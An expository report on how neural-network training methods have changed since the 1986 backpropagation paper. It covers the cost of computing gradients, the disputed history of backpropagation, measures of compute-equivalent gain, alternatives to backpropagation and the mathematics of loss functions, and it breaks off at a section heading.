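# Algorithmic progress in neural networks since the 1980s, and whether it amounts to new mathematics

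## Neural networks in 1986 and what would count as new mathematics

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A computer finds good values for them by working through examples. It measures how wrong the network's answers are, works out how each weight affected the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers all learn this way. The procedure spread after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed what it could do. It is still the standard training method, which raises the question of in what sense the algorithms have progressed since then.

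Published assessments of algorithmic progress seem to conflict. In the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) wrote that the core ideas had not changed substantially since the 1980s. They attributed most of the improvement between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets and larger networks, though a few algorithmic changes also helped noticeably. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), starts from an estimate that better methods cut the arithmetic needed to train a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their own small-scale experiments, together with figures from other papers, account for less than a hundredfold of that reduction. Part of the difference between the two assessments is that they cover different periods. But "progress" can also mean either greater efficiency or new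 mathematics, and a method can greatly reduce the computation needed for training without containing any mathematics that was new when it appeared.

### Layers, loss and gradient

A network takes in a list of numbers, x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its building block is the layer, which computes

y = f(Wx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row for each output number. To compute an output number, the layer multiplies each input by the matching weight in that number's row, adds up the products, adds a constant from the list b (the bias), and applies a fixed function f, the activation function, to the total. Each output number is the value of one unit, or "neuron". The biases are adjustable, like the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues treated a bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and counts of a network's weights usually include biases.

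A network composes layers, feeding the output of one into the next. With two layers it is

y = f₂(W₂ f₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Without the activation function, the second layer would add nothing, because W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x, which is again one table times x. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The best single linear formula outputs 0.5 in all four cases. Two units in a middle, or "hidden", layer are enough to compute the function exactly. The units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Two 0s give 0, a single 1 gives 1, and two 1s give 2 − 2 = 0.

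Nobody can pick thousands of weights by hand like that, which is why networks need training. It starts from small random weights and a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared error,

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual value of an output unit, d is the desired value, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one per weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Then every weight takes a small step downhill:

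w := w − (learning rate) × gradient

Suppose a weight is 0.50, its derivative is 2, and the learning rate, a small number that the researcher picks, is 0.01. A positive derivative means that raising the weight would raise the loss, so the computer lowers the weight to 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. It then recalculates the gradient at the new weights and takes another step, repeating this thousands or millions of times.

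Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradient over all their examples before each step. This was practical for one of their tasks, detecting whether a row of six binary inputs is mirror-symmetric, because there are only 64 possible inputs. The network learned the task in 1,425 sweeps through them. Computing the full gradient before each step is wasteful with a million examples. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch. With batches of 100, it can take ten thousand steps with the computation needed for one exact step. Each estimate is noisy, but much of the noise averages out over many steps.

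Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find good weights, because the loss can have many local minima and the procedure may settle in a poor one. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this. They offered no proof that it would seldom matter, but reported that in their experience networks very rarely got stuck in a minimum much worse than the best solution. When one did, adding a few connections gave it a way out.

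### A digit reader of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) applied the method to a real problem. They used 9,298 handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Each was a grey-scale image of 16 by 16 pixels, so x was a list of 256 numbers. The network had ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

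The main idea of the design is in its first layer. Each unit there receives input from only a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, and 64 units, covering 64 different places, share the same 25 weights. Together they detect one small feature, such as an edge, wherever it occurs in the image. This operation is a convolution, long familiar from signal processing. Twelve such groups make up the layer, which therefore has 19,968 connections but only 1,068 independent weights. A second layer applies the same kind of operation to the output of the first. Two ordinary layers of 30 and 10 units follow, with every unit connected to everything in the layer before. In all, the network has 64,660 connections and 9,760 independent weights.

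The activation function was a scaled hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, and the loss was the mean squared error. LeCun and colleagues used a batch size of one, changing the weights after each image, and always presented the images in the same order. They also scaled the steps using an approximation to the second derivatives of the loss. After 23 passes through the training images, which took three days on a Sun workstation, the network misread 10 of the training images (0.14%) and 102 of the test images (5.0%). A network with one hidden layer of 40 units and no shared weights misread 8.1% of the test images.

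### The parts that can change

Each element of that description was a choice, and the network is small enough that researchers have since replaced parts of it with modern ones and rerun it on a laptop.

| Part | What it settles | In the 1989 digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient computation | How to obtain the derivatives | Backpropagation |
| Loss | What counts as an error, and how heavily | Mean squared error |
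| Optimiser | How gradients become changes of the weights | One step per image, scaled by approximate second derivatives |
| Functions inside the network | How a unit responds to its total input | Scaled hyperbolic tangent |
| Architecture | Which units connect, and which share weights | Two convolutional layers, then two fully connected ones |
| Data | What the network learns from | 7,291 images |
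| Compute | How much arithmetic the training run performs | 23 passes in three days |

In practice, researchers often change several parts at once. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a second digit reader by the same team. It had a different architecture with only 2,578 weights, learned from 2,549 printed digits as well as the 7,291 handwritten ones, and trained for 30 passes. Its error rate was 3.4%, compared with 5.0% for the first reader, but 700 of its test images were printed digits, on which it made no mistakes. On the handwritten digits alone, its error rate works out to about 4.6%. How much of that small gain came from the architecture, the added data or the longer training can't be determined from the published numbers.

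### Training compute and compute-equivalent gain

A bigger computer can lower the loss with no new idea at all, so any measure of algorithmic progress has to take compute out. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of them that a training run uses. There is a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide that a research group tracking AI trends uses for its database:

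training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes

The 2 is there because each connection requires one multiplication and one addition. The 3 covers a forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes twice as much because each layer needs two sets of derivatives, one for its own weights and one to pass to the layer below, and each set takes about as much work as the forward pass.

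For the 1989 network, the rule gives 2 × 64,660 × 3 × 7,291 × 23, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. This estimate is rough because it omits the computation of second derivatives. Epoch AI estimates that training the original transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred million times as much.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined the compute-equivalent gain, which compares methods on this scale. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the new one's performance. The paper defined it for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a search engine, but the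 definition fits any change of method.

In a hypothetical example, an old recipe reaches a loss of 3.2 with 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a new recipe reaches 3.0 with the same amount. If the old recipe needs 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 3.0, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Gundlach and colleagues instead ask by what factor a developer could cut compute and still match the old result. They count everything except compute as part of the "algorithm", including the architecture, the optimiser and the split between model size and amount of data. The two versions agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but the gain can vary. A method might give a 5-fold gain at one compute budget and a 50-fold gain at a much larger one, so they write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and give a single number only for a stated budget.

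The measure has other limits. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, while many techniques help with only one kind of task. Gundlach and colleagues add that the gain is undefined if the old method levels off before it matches the new one, since no amount of compute would then close the gap. This may be true of weight sharing. The plain network that LeCun and colleagues tried had 10,690 weights, slightly more than the convolutional one, but only a sixth of the connections, so each pass took about a sixth of the arithmetic. To measure the gain from weight sharing, someone would have to enlarge the plain network and train it longer until it also got down to 5.0% error, which it might never do with only 7,291 training images.

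### Four grades of novelty

Compute-equivalent gain measures usefulness. There is no accepted scale for mathematical novelty, so this report uses its own four grades, described below.

- **(a) Known mathematics applied to networks.** Someone takes a formula or technique from statistics, numerical analysis or another field and uses it in a network.
- **(b) A new algorithm assembled from known mathematics.** The combination is new, but a mathematician of the time could have followed every step without learning any new theory.
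- **(c) A new theorem about networks.** This needs a precise statement and a proof, for example that a certain training rule converges under stated conditions.
- **(d) A new concept that mathematics outside the field takes up.** Claude Shannon's entropy is the model here. Shannon introduced it in 1948 to analyse communication, and about ten years later Andrei Kolmogorov carried it into the theory of dynamical systems, where it distinguished systems that earlier methods could not tell apart.

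The grade depends on what mathematicians already knew at the time of the change. A single method can receive more than one grade, if somebody invents it as an algorithm (b) and somebody else later proves a theorem about it (c). Choosing between (a) and (b) takes judgement. Convolution was old in 1989, and an earlier system from LeCun's group had used convolutions with hand-designed coefficients. LeCun and colleagues then used backpropagation to find the coefficients, under the constraint that many connections share one weight. That seems slightly closer to (b) than to (a). Grade (d) depends on what outsiders do afterwards, so it may be too early to give it to a recent idea.

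There is no reason to expect a change's grade to match how much it improves networks. The improvement depends on what was holding networks back at the time, and adopting a standard tool that researchers have overlooked for years can help a great deal because the tool is already developed. Goodfellow and colleagues describe such a case. Squared error was the popular loss in the 1980s and 1990s, but cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, gradually replaced it as ideas spread from statistics. The switch greatly improved networks whose outputs had learned slowly under squared error. By the test above, this change is grade (a).

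New mathematics can also leave the training of neural networks unchanged. The same chapter cites a theorem that Uwe Naumann published in 2008 about finding the order of operations that computes a gradient with the least computation. He proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The theorem was new mathematics and applies to derivatives of all kinds, including those used in neural networks. It did not reduce the computation needed for training, and people went on using backpropagation.

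## The origins of backpropagation and what has changed since

Backpropagation always computes a gradient in the same order, from the loss back to the first layer. This order takes little computation, though it is not guaranteed to be the best one. A network with two weights is enough to show how it works.

### A worked example

The computer multiplies an input x by a weight w₁ and passes the product through the sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the result, h, by a second weight w₂ to get the output y. The loss E is half the squared difference between y and the desired output d. Let x = 2, d = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. In the table, ∂E/∂h is the rate at which E changes as h alone changes, and values are rounded to four decimal places.

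| Pass | Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | a | w₁ × x | 1.0000 |
| Forward | h | σ(a) | 0.7311 |
| Forward | y | w₂ × h | 1.4621 |
| Forward | E | ½(y − d)² | 0.1068 |
| Backward | ∂E/∂y | y − d | 0.4621 |
| Backward | ∂E/∂w₂ | ∂E/∂y × h | 0.3378 |
| Backward | ∂E/∂h | ∂E/∂y × w₂ | 0.9242 |
| Backward | ∂E/∂a | ∂E/∂h × h(1 − h) | 0.1817 |
| Backward | ∂E/∂w₁ | ∂E/∂a × x | 0.3634 |

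The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus repeatedly. If h affects y and y affects E, the effect of h on E is the product of the two rates. Because w₂ is 2, raising h slightly raises y by twice as much, so ∂E/∂h is twice ∂E/∂y. The slope of the sigmoid equals h(1 − h), so the computer can calculate it from h, which it already has.

Nudging a weight gives an independent check on the backward pass. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 and repeating the forward pass raises the loss from 0.1067761 to 0.1071397, or 0.3636 per unit of w₁. The backward pass gave 0.3634, and the small gap arises because the nudge was not infinitely small. Both derivatives are positive, so both weights should come down. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.1068 to 0.0836.

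### The cost of a gradient

Nudging each weight in turn could in principle replace the backward pass, but it takes one forward pass per weight, plus one for the starting point. The 1989 digit reader had 9,760 independent weights, so every gradient would have required 9,761 forward passes.

The chain rule alone doesn't remove this problem, because there are wasteful ways to apply it. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, a weight in the first layer can influence a given output along 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, paths. The derivative is a sum over all these paths, which are too many to compute one by one. Backpropagation instead computes one number for each unit, the effect of that unit on the loss, and reuses it for every path through the unit. In the table above, ∂E/∂y appears in the calculation for both weights, but the computer calculates it only once.

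Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give an example unrelated to neural networks, the product of n numbers. Computing this product takes n − 1 multiplications. Each of its n derivatives is the product of all the numbers but one, so computing them separately takes roughly n² multiplications. The backward procedure reuses partial products to compute all the derivatives in a number of steps proportional to n.

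Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky published the general theorem in 1984. Suppose a program computes one number from n inputs in T elementary operations, each with a limited number of arguments and with derivatives that take few operations to compute. Then another program can compute that number and its whole gradient in at most C × T operations. The constant C depends on which operations are permitted, but not on n or the function.

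Published values of C differ, mostly because people count different things. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version with C = 3 in 1983, but Gasnikov and colleagues point out that it counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. For example, if the forward pass multiplies u by v, the backward pass multiplies the derivative of the result by v to get the effect of u, and by u to get the effect of v, so there are three multiplications in place of one. Adding the two products to running totals takes two more operations, for a total of five. This matches the bound in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), which is a factor of 5 for polynomials when additions are counted too. For programs in general, the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. The rule of thumb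 for training compute is in the same range, with a forward and backward pass together taking as much compute as three forward passes.

Even specialists found it surprising that computing a gradient takes so little work. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who complained in 1982 of a "common misconception" that computing the gradient of a function of n variables takes about n + 1 times as much computation as evaluating the function. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

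The bound holds only when the program outputs a single number. For m outputs, the computation needed to find all their derivatives can grow in proportion to m, and Griewank gives a simple function for which no method can avoid this. The bound applies to training because the loss combines all the errors into one number. There are n² second derivatives, and the standard way to compute them all takes about n times as long as computing the gradient, which is one reason most optimisers use only first derivatives.

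### From flight paths to neural networks

Control engineers were the first to send derivatives backwards through a sequence of steps. Henry Kelley did it in 1960, and Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus developed the approach over the next two years. They wanted to choose a series of commands, such as the steering of an aircraft, that would bring a system to a good final state. An early command affects everything after it, so they started from the final state and worked back to find how much each command affected the result. A layered network has the same form, with layers in place of moments in time and weights in place of commands.

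The general algorithm is usually credited to Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki whose 1970 master's thesis was about rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of every operation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much these errors would change the final answer. He needed the derivatives of the final answer with respect to every intermediate result, and he computed them all in one backward sweep through the program. The method worked for any program made of differentiable steps. Griewank, who spoke to him about it, reports that Linnainmaa did not promote it as an efficient way to get gradients, published part of it in English only in 1976, and got little response until the late 1980s.

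Several other people also invented the method. According to Griewank, Ostrowski used it for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa, and Bert Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 while trying to make a compiler produce efficient derivative code. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself.

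Paul Werbos is the key early figure in backpropagation for neural networks. His 1974 Harvard thesis used backward derivatives to fit a political forecasting model, and in 1982 he proposed the method for training networks. David Rumelhart arrived at it independently the same year. Yann LeCun and David Parker each described versions in 1985, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper in 1986.

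Credit for backpropagation is still disputed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who has campaigned on the question for years, argues in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that Linnainmaa published the method, that Werbos applied it to networks, and that the work of 1985–86 was an experimental analysis of a known method. His sharper criticism is that several people who republished it in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work, even in later surveys. He also argues that there was still something to invent after Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676, because backpropagation applies the rule efficiently and many other methods do not. The cost theorem supports him on this point. Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, because his history gives a prominent place to his own group's work.

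The usual reply is that the 1986 paper was the first to show that hidden units trained this way learn to represent useful features of a task that nobody had designed. Schmidhuber grants that the experiments demonstrated this, but adds that computing had become about a thousand times cheaper since 1970, and that Shun-ichi Amari had already used stochastic gradient descent in the late 1960s to train a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, and found that it learned useful internal representations. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that there had been at least three independent discoveries and that his group had not known of the earlier ones, though perhaps it should have searched harder.

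Separating the algorithm, its use in networks and the evidence that it worked resolves much of this disagreement. Linnainmaa has the best-documented claim to the general algorithm, Werbos to proposing it for networks, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams to the 1986 demonstration that persuaded other researchers. The missing citations are a fair criticism, but they don't show copying. On this report's scale of novelty, Linnainmaa's algorithm is grade (b), a new procedure built from known calculus. Training networks with it in the 1980s was grade (a), because the technique was by then more than ten years old.

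### What changed around the calculation

The rule for passing derivatives backwards is still the one in the table above. The changes since then are in who writes the backward pass, how much of the forward pass the computer keeps, which operations a network may contain, and how precisely the computer does the arithmetic.

**Software.** In the 1980s, a researcher who invented a new kind of layer also had to work out its derivatives and program them by hand. Automatic differentiation software now does both. During the forward pass, it records each basic operation and its inputs on what is often called a tape. It then goes through the tape in reverse, applying a built-in derivative rule to each operation to compute the gradient. Meteorologists and oceanographers were among the first users, because they needed to adjust the starting state of a simulation until it matched observations. The neural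 network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use the same method. They do not reduce the arithmetic in a training run, so they do not directly contribute to the compute-equivalent gain. But they let researchers try a new architecture in an afternoon, which probably sped up many of the changes described in later sections.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, such as h in the example, and the simplest approach is to keep them all in memory. In *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, Qin and Huang (2026) calculate how much memory this takes for a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). With eight texts of 4,096 tokens each, the stored results take about 69 gigabytes, which nearly fills an 80-gigabyte processor even without the model's weights.

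Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Suppose a network has 100 layers. The computer stores the output of every tenth layer, then recomputes one block of ten layers at a time, so it holds about 20 sets of results at once instead of 100. This requires one extra forward pass. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so checkpointing adds about a third. Measured only by training compute, it is a step backwards, but it lets developers train models that would not otherwise fit on their machines. Griewank traces the idea back to work on Turing machines from 1973.

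Backpropagation needs derivatives, but modern networks are full of operations such as max(0, a), which has a corner at 0 and no derivative there. Software picks a value for the slope at the corner, usually 0, and this can produce wrong answers. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example |t| − |t|, which is always 0 and so has slope 0. At t = 0 each term has a corner, and any slope between −1 and 1 is a defensible choice for it. If a program chose 1 for the first and −1 for the second, it would report a slope of 2. By 1987 Yurii Nesterov, who helped prove the 1984 theorem, had worked out rules for making such choices consistently. Much later, Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels described what ordinary software computes in these cases, which they call a conservative field, and this is enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent still converges under suitable conditions. Practitioners had found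 long before then that corners seldom cause trouble.

Rounding is a harder case because its graph is a staircase. Its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so the layers before it would learn nothing. A common fix, the straight-through estimator, rounds in the forward pass and treats rounding as if it had slope 1 in the backward pass. The result often points in a useful direction, even though it is not the true gradient.

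**Random sampling.** Some networks draw a random number partway through, for example from a bell curve whose mean μ and spread s come from earlier layers. It isn't obvious how to differentiate a random draw. The reparametrisation trick, which became popular around 2014 with networks that generate images, is to draw a standard random number ε first and then compute

z = μ + sε

The randomness is now an ordinary input, and z = μ + sε depends smoothly on μ and s. If μ = 1, s = 0.5 and the draw is ε = 0.8, then z = 1.4. With a loss of z², the derivative with respect to z is 2.8. The derivative with respect to μ is therefore 2.8 × 1 = 2.8, and the derivative with respect to s is 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24. These values vary from draw to draw, but over many draws their averages approach 2 and 1, the exact derivatives of the average loss. The method uses a change of variables taught in a first course in probability.

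**Precision.** Computers of the 1980s and 1990s typically stored each number in 32 or 64 bits. Modern processors are much faster with 16 bits or fewer, but the usual 16-bit format cannot represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and derivatives can be smaller than that. A standard recipe from 2017 multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every derivative 1,024 times larger, which keeps it from being rounded to zero. The computer then divides the derivatives by 1,024 before it changes the weights, and it keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small changes are not lost. Lower precision makes training faster and cheaper on the same hardware, but it does not reduce the number of operations (FLOP).

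### Attempts to replace backpropagation

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, has been one of the method's more persistent doubters. When Rumelhart described it to him in 1982, he objected that it would get stuck in local minima. He preferred Boltzmann machines, networks of randomly switching units in which each connection learns from the two units it joins, and returned to backpropagation only after these turned out to be very slow. In the 1990s he still called it the less satisfying idea. By 2017 he was criticizing the field as a whole. "Most conferences consist of making minor variations," he told MIT Technology Review for *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), adding that researchers should instead be asking what was deficient in their methods. The same article raised the possibility that backpropagation might yield few further advances and that progress might level off. Progress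 continued, and developers trained the large language models of the following years with backpropagation.

Researchers have practical reasons besides memory use to look for alternatives to backpropagation. A layer's weights can't be updated until the gradient has passed back through all the deeper layers. Some experimental optical and analogue chips can run a network's forward pass very efficiently but have no easy way to run the backward pass. Neuroscientists also doubt that the brain could do anything similar, because the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, in reverse.

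Feedback alignment, from 2016, drops that last requirement. In the worked example, the backward pass multiplied ∂E/∂y by w₂. Feedback alignment multiplies it by a fixed random number instead, say 0.7. The derivative for w₁ is then 0.127 rather than the true 0.363, but it has the right sign, so w₁ still moves in the correct direction. With a negative random number, w₁ would at first move the wrong way. The method can work because training tends to align the forward weights with the random ones.

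Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, proposed in 2022, has no backward pass. Training adjusts each layer's weights so that the layer's own units respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Qin and Huang note that researchers have validated it only on small classifiers. They find that methods in this family either perform worse when scaled up to transformers, need a network that is already trained, or follow a biased estimate of the gradient.

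The best result at scale so far comes from a compromise in *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which divided 24-layer language models into two or four modules and used ordinary backpropagation within each module but let no gradient pass between them. Each module had to predict the next token by itself, using a small temporary network followed by a table that turns internal numbers into a score for each token. Earlier methods of this kind gave each module its own table. *SOLO* gave every module a copy of the final module's table from the previous training step, which passes on some of what the deepest layers have learned without making the other modules wait for it.

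Yin and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 2 billion weights, on 15 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, where lower is better. Backpropagation reached 20.9, two modules 21.6 and four modules 22.2. Average accuracy on six language tasks was 46.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%, in the same order. Four modules cut the peak memory per processor from 48 to 27 gigabytes. When different processors held different layers, training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as with backpropagation. The method saves memory and waiting time, but the temporary networks add 11–13% to the arithmetic even with two modules, and the predictions are slightly worse, so the compute-equivalent gain is below 1. The method also still uses backpropagation within blocks of six or twelve layers. Yin and colleagues did not try modules of three layers because the extra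 networks would have required too much computation.

Other researchers keep a single loss for the whole network and estimate its gradient without a backward pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) proposed the forward gradient. The computer picks a random direction to move all the weights in, finds the slope of the loss in that direction during a single forward pass, and multiplies the direction by the slope. In the worked example, the true gradient is (0.363, 0.338). If the random direction is (1, −0.5), the slope is 0.363 − 0.169 = 0.194, and the estimate is (0.194, −0.097), in which the second number has the wrong sign. The estimate is exactly right on average over random directions, but its noise grows with the number of weights because each estimate uses a single slope for all of them.

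Qin and Huang's experiments show how serious this is. They trained a language model with 16 million weights from scratch. Backpropagation reached a perplexity of 150 (lower is better), while forward gradients alone reached 2,885. They then computed the output layer's gradient exactly, which is easy and covers 80% of the weights, and used forward gradients only for the rest. At first this gave 1,733, worse than the 668 they got by leaving those other weights at their random starting values. Taking much smaller steps with the noisy forward gradients lowered the perplexity to 387. So forward gradients improved the inner layers, but the result was still far worse than with backpropagation, and each step took 3.2 times as long.

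Evolution strategies need even less information. They treat the network as a black box, try many random changes to the weights, and move towards the changes that scored well. If f is the score, w the weights, σ the size of the changes and ε₁ to ε_N the random directions, the estimated gradient is

(1/σN) Σ f(w + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The formula doesn't require f to be smooth, so the network can contain rounding or other steps that aren't smooth. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method much faster on modern processors by giving the random changes a simple structure that takes little memory to store and little computation to apply. They also proved that, with small enough changes, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. In that setting, evolution strategies use more computation to approximate the direction that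 backpropagation computes exactly.

Training a language model from scratch without backpropagation can take far more computation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small one that works entirely in 8-bit whole numbers, testing up to 1,048,576 random changes per update. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character, better than the 3.58 of a transformer trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, a weak optimiser for language models. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) reports a transformer also trained without gradients, for 48 hours, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. It predicted the right character 47% of the time. Its sample text is mostly real English words, with a few invented ones such as "shousage", but the sentences make no sense.

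Fine-tuning a trained model without backpropagation is much easier than training one from scratch. MeZO, a method from 2023, compares the loss at just two points along one random direction per update, and needs little more memory than running the model. People have used it to fine-tune language models with results close to those of backpropagation. But Sarkar and colleagues found that a similarly tiny number of trials worked badly for training from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of weights using only about 30 random changes per update.

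Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train models with up to 14 billion weights. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. They could not compare this result with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, because GRPO did not fit in memory at that size. On an arithmetic puzzle, with a 1.5-billion-weight model and equal hardware and time, evolution strategies reached 35% and GRPO 23%. Both models had a recurrent design that leaves an unusual amount of memory free for testing many changes at once. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary transformers.

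Researchers have not settled why so few trials are enough here. A trained model may need to change in only a few directions to get better at a task, which would make random search far more efficient than the number of weights suggests. Backpropagation also has less of an advantage in this kind of training, where the only feedback is one score for a whole answer, because the gradient it computes is a noisy estimate based on a limited number of sampled answers.

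## Loss functions from squared error to rewards and preferences

The backward pass starts at the loss. In a network with one output unit, every derivative further back is a multiple of the loss's derivative with respect to that unit's input. If this derivative is close to zero, the network learns almost nothing from the example, however wrong its answer was. This problem can occur with squared error when the output unit is a sigmoid, as it often was in the 1980s, but cross-entropy avoids it.

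### Two gradients compared

Suppose a network has a single output, the probability that an image shows a 3. The last layer produces a raw score z, the logit, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability p. The target y is 1 if the image shows a 3 and 0 otherwise. All the weights affect the loss through z, so we can compare loss functions by their derivatives with respect to z.

Half the squared error is ½(p − y)², and its derivative with respect to p is p − y. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), and the chain rule multiplies the two:

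∂E/∂z = (p − y) p(1 − p)

Cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which is just −ln p when the image is a 3. Its derivative with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid cancels the denominator:

∂C/∂z = p − y

Suppose the image is a 3 and the network gives p = 0.01. The derivative has magnitude 0.0098 under squared error and 0.99 under cross-entropy, about 101 times as large.

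| Probability given to the right answer | Size of derivative, half squared error | Size of derivative, cross-entropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 11 |

Under squared error, the derivative is largest at p = 1/3 and shrinks as p falls toward 0 and the mistake becomes more confident. The cross-entropy derivative is at least four times as large everywhere. A higher learning rate could make up for that factor of four, but not for the rest of the gap. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on the logit alone takes 56 steps to get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 under cross-entropy, and about 1,150 with half the squared error as the loss. Quadrupling the learning rate for squared error still takes about 290 steps.

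### What each loss assumes about the data

Both losses come from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. The probabilities of independent examples multiply, so statisticians take the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, then negate it to get a quantity to minimise.

If the target is a real number y, equal to the network's output m plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, then the probability density of y is proportional to e^(−(y − m)²/2). Minus its logarithm is half the squared error, ½(y − m)², plus a constant. A yes-or-no target, which can't have bell-curve noise, can be treated as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up 1 with probability p. The probability of the outcome y is then pʸ(1 − p)¹⁻ʸ, and minus its logarithm is the cross-entropy.

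Hinton (1989) gave both interpretations in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of the field, and credited Richard Golden with the one for squared error. He concluded that the correct choice depends on how the outputs are most naturally interpreted. The same reasoning works for other kinds of output. *Deep Feedforward Networks* recommends it as a general recipe, because choosing a probability distribution for the targets determines the loss.

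Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the same predictions minimize both squared error and cross-entropy. If 30% of the images with a certain blurred shape are 3s, both losses are lowest on average when the network assigns that shape a probability of 0.3 of being a 3. Glenn Brier proposed squared error in 1950 as a score for probabilistic weather forecasts. The two losses differ in how training reaches these predictions, and in which errors it reduces first when the network can't fit everything.

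All of this mathematics was already old in 1986. Legendre introduced least squares in 1805 and Gauss gave it a probabilistic treatment in 1809, according to a review of Waterhouse's *Gauss's first argument for least squares* (1990). Ronald Fisher developed maximum likelihood between 1912 and 1922. The sigmoid is the logistic function, a nineteenth-century formula for population growth. Statisticians later adopted it for measuring the potency of drugs and poisons, according to Cramer's *The Origins of Logistic Regression* (2002). Joseph Berkson coined the word "logit" in 1944, according to Wikipedia's *Logistic regression*, and did much to popularise logistic regression. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood is a neural network with no hidden layer, a sigmoid output and the cross-entropy loss.

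### Cross-entropy in the networks of the 1980s

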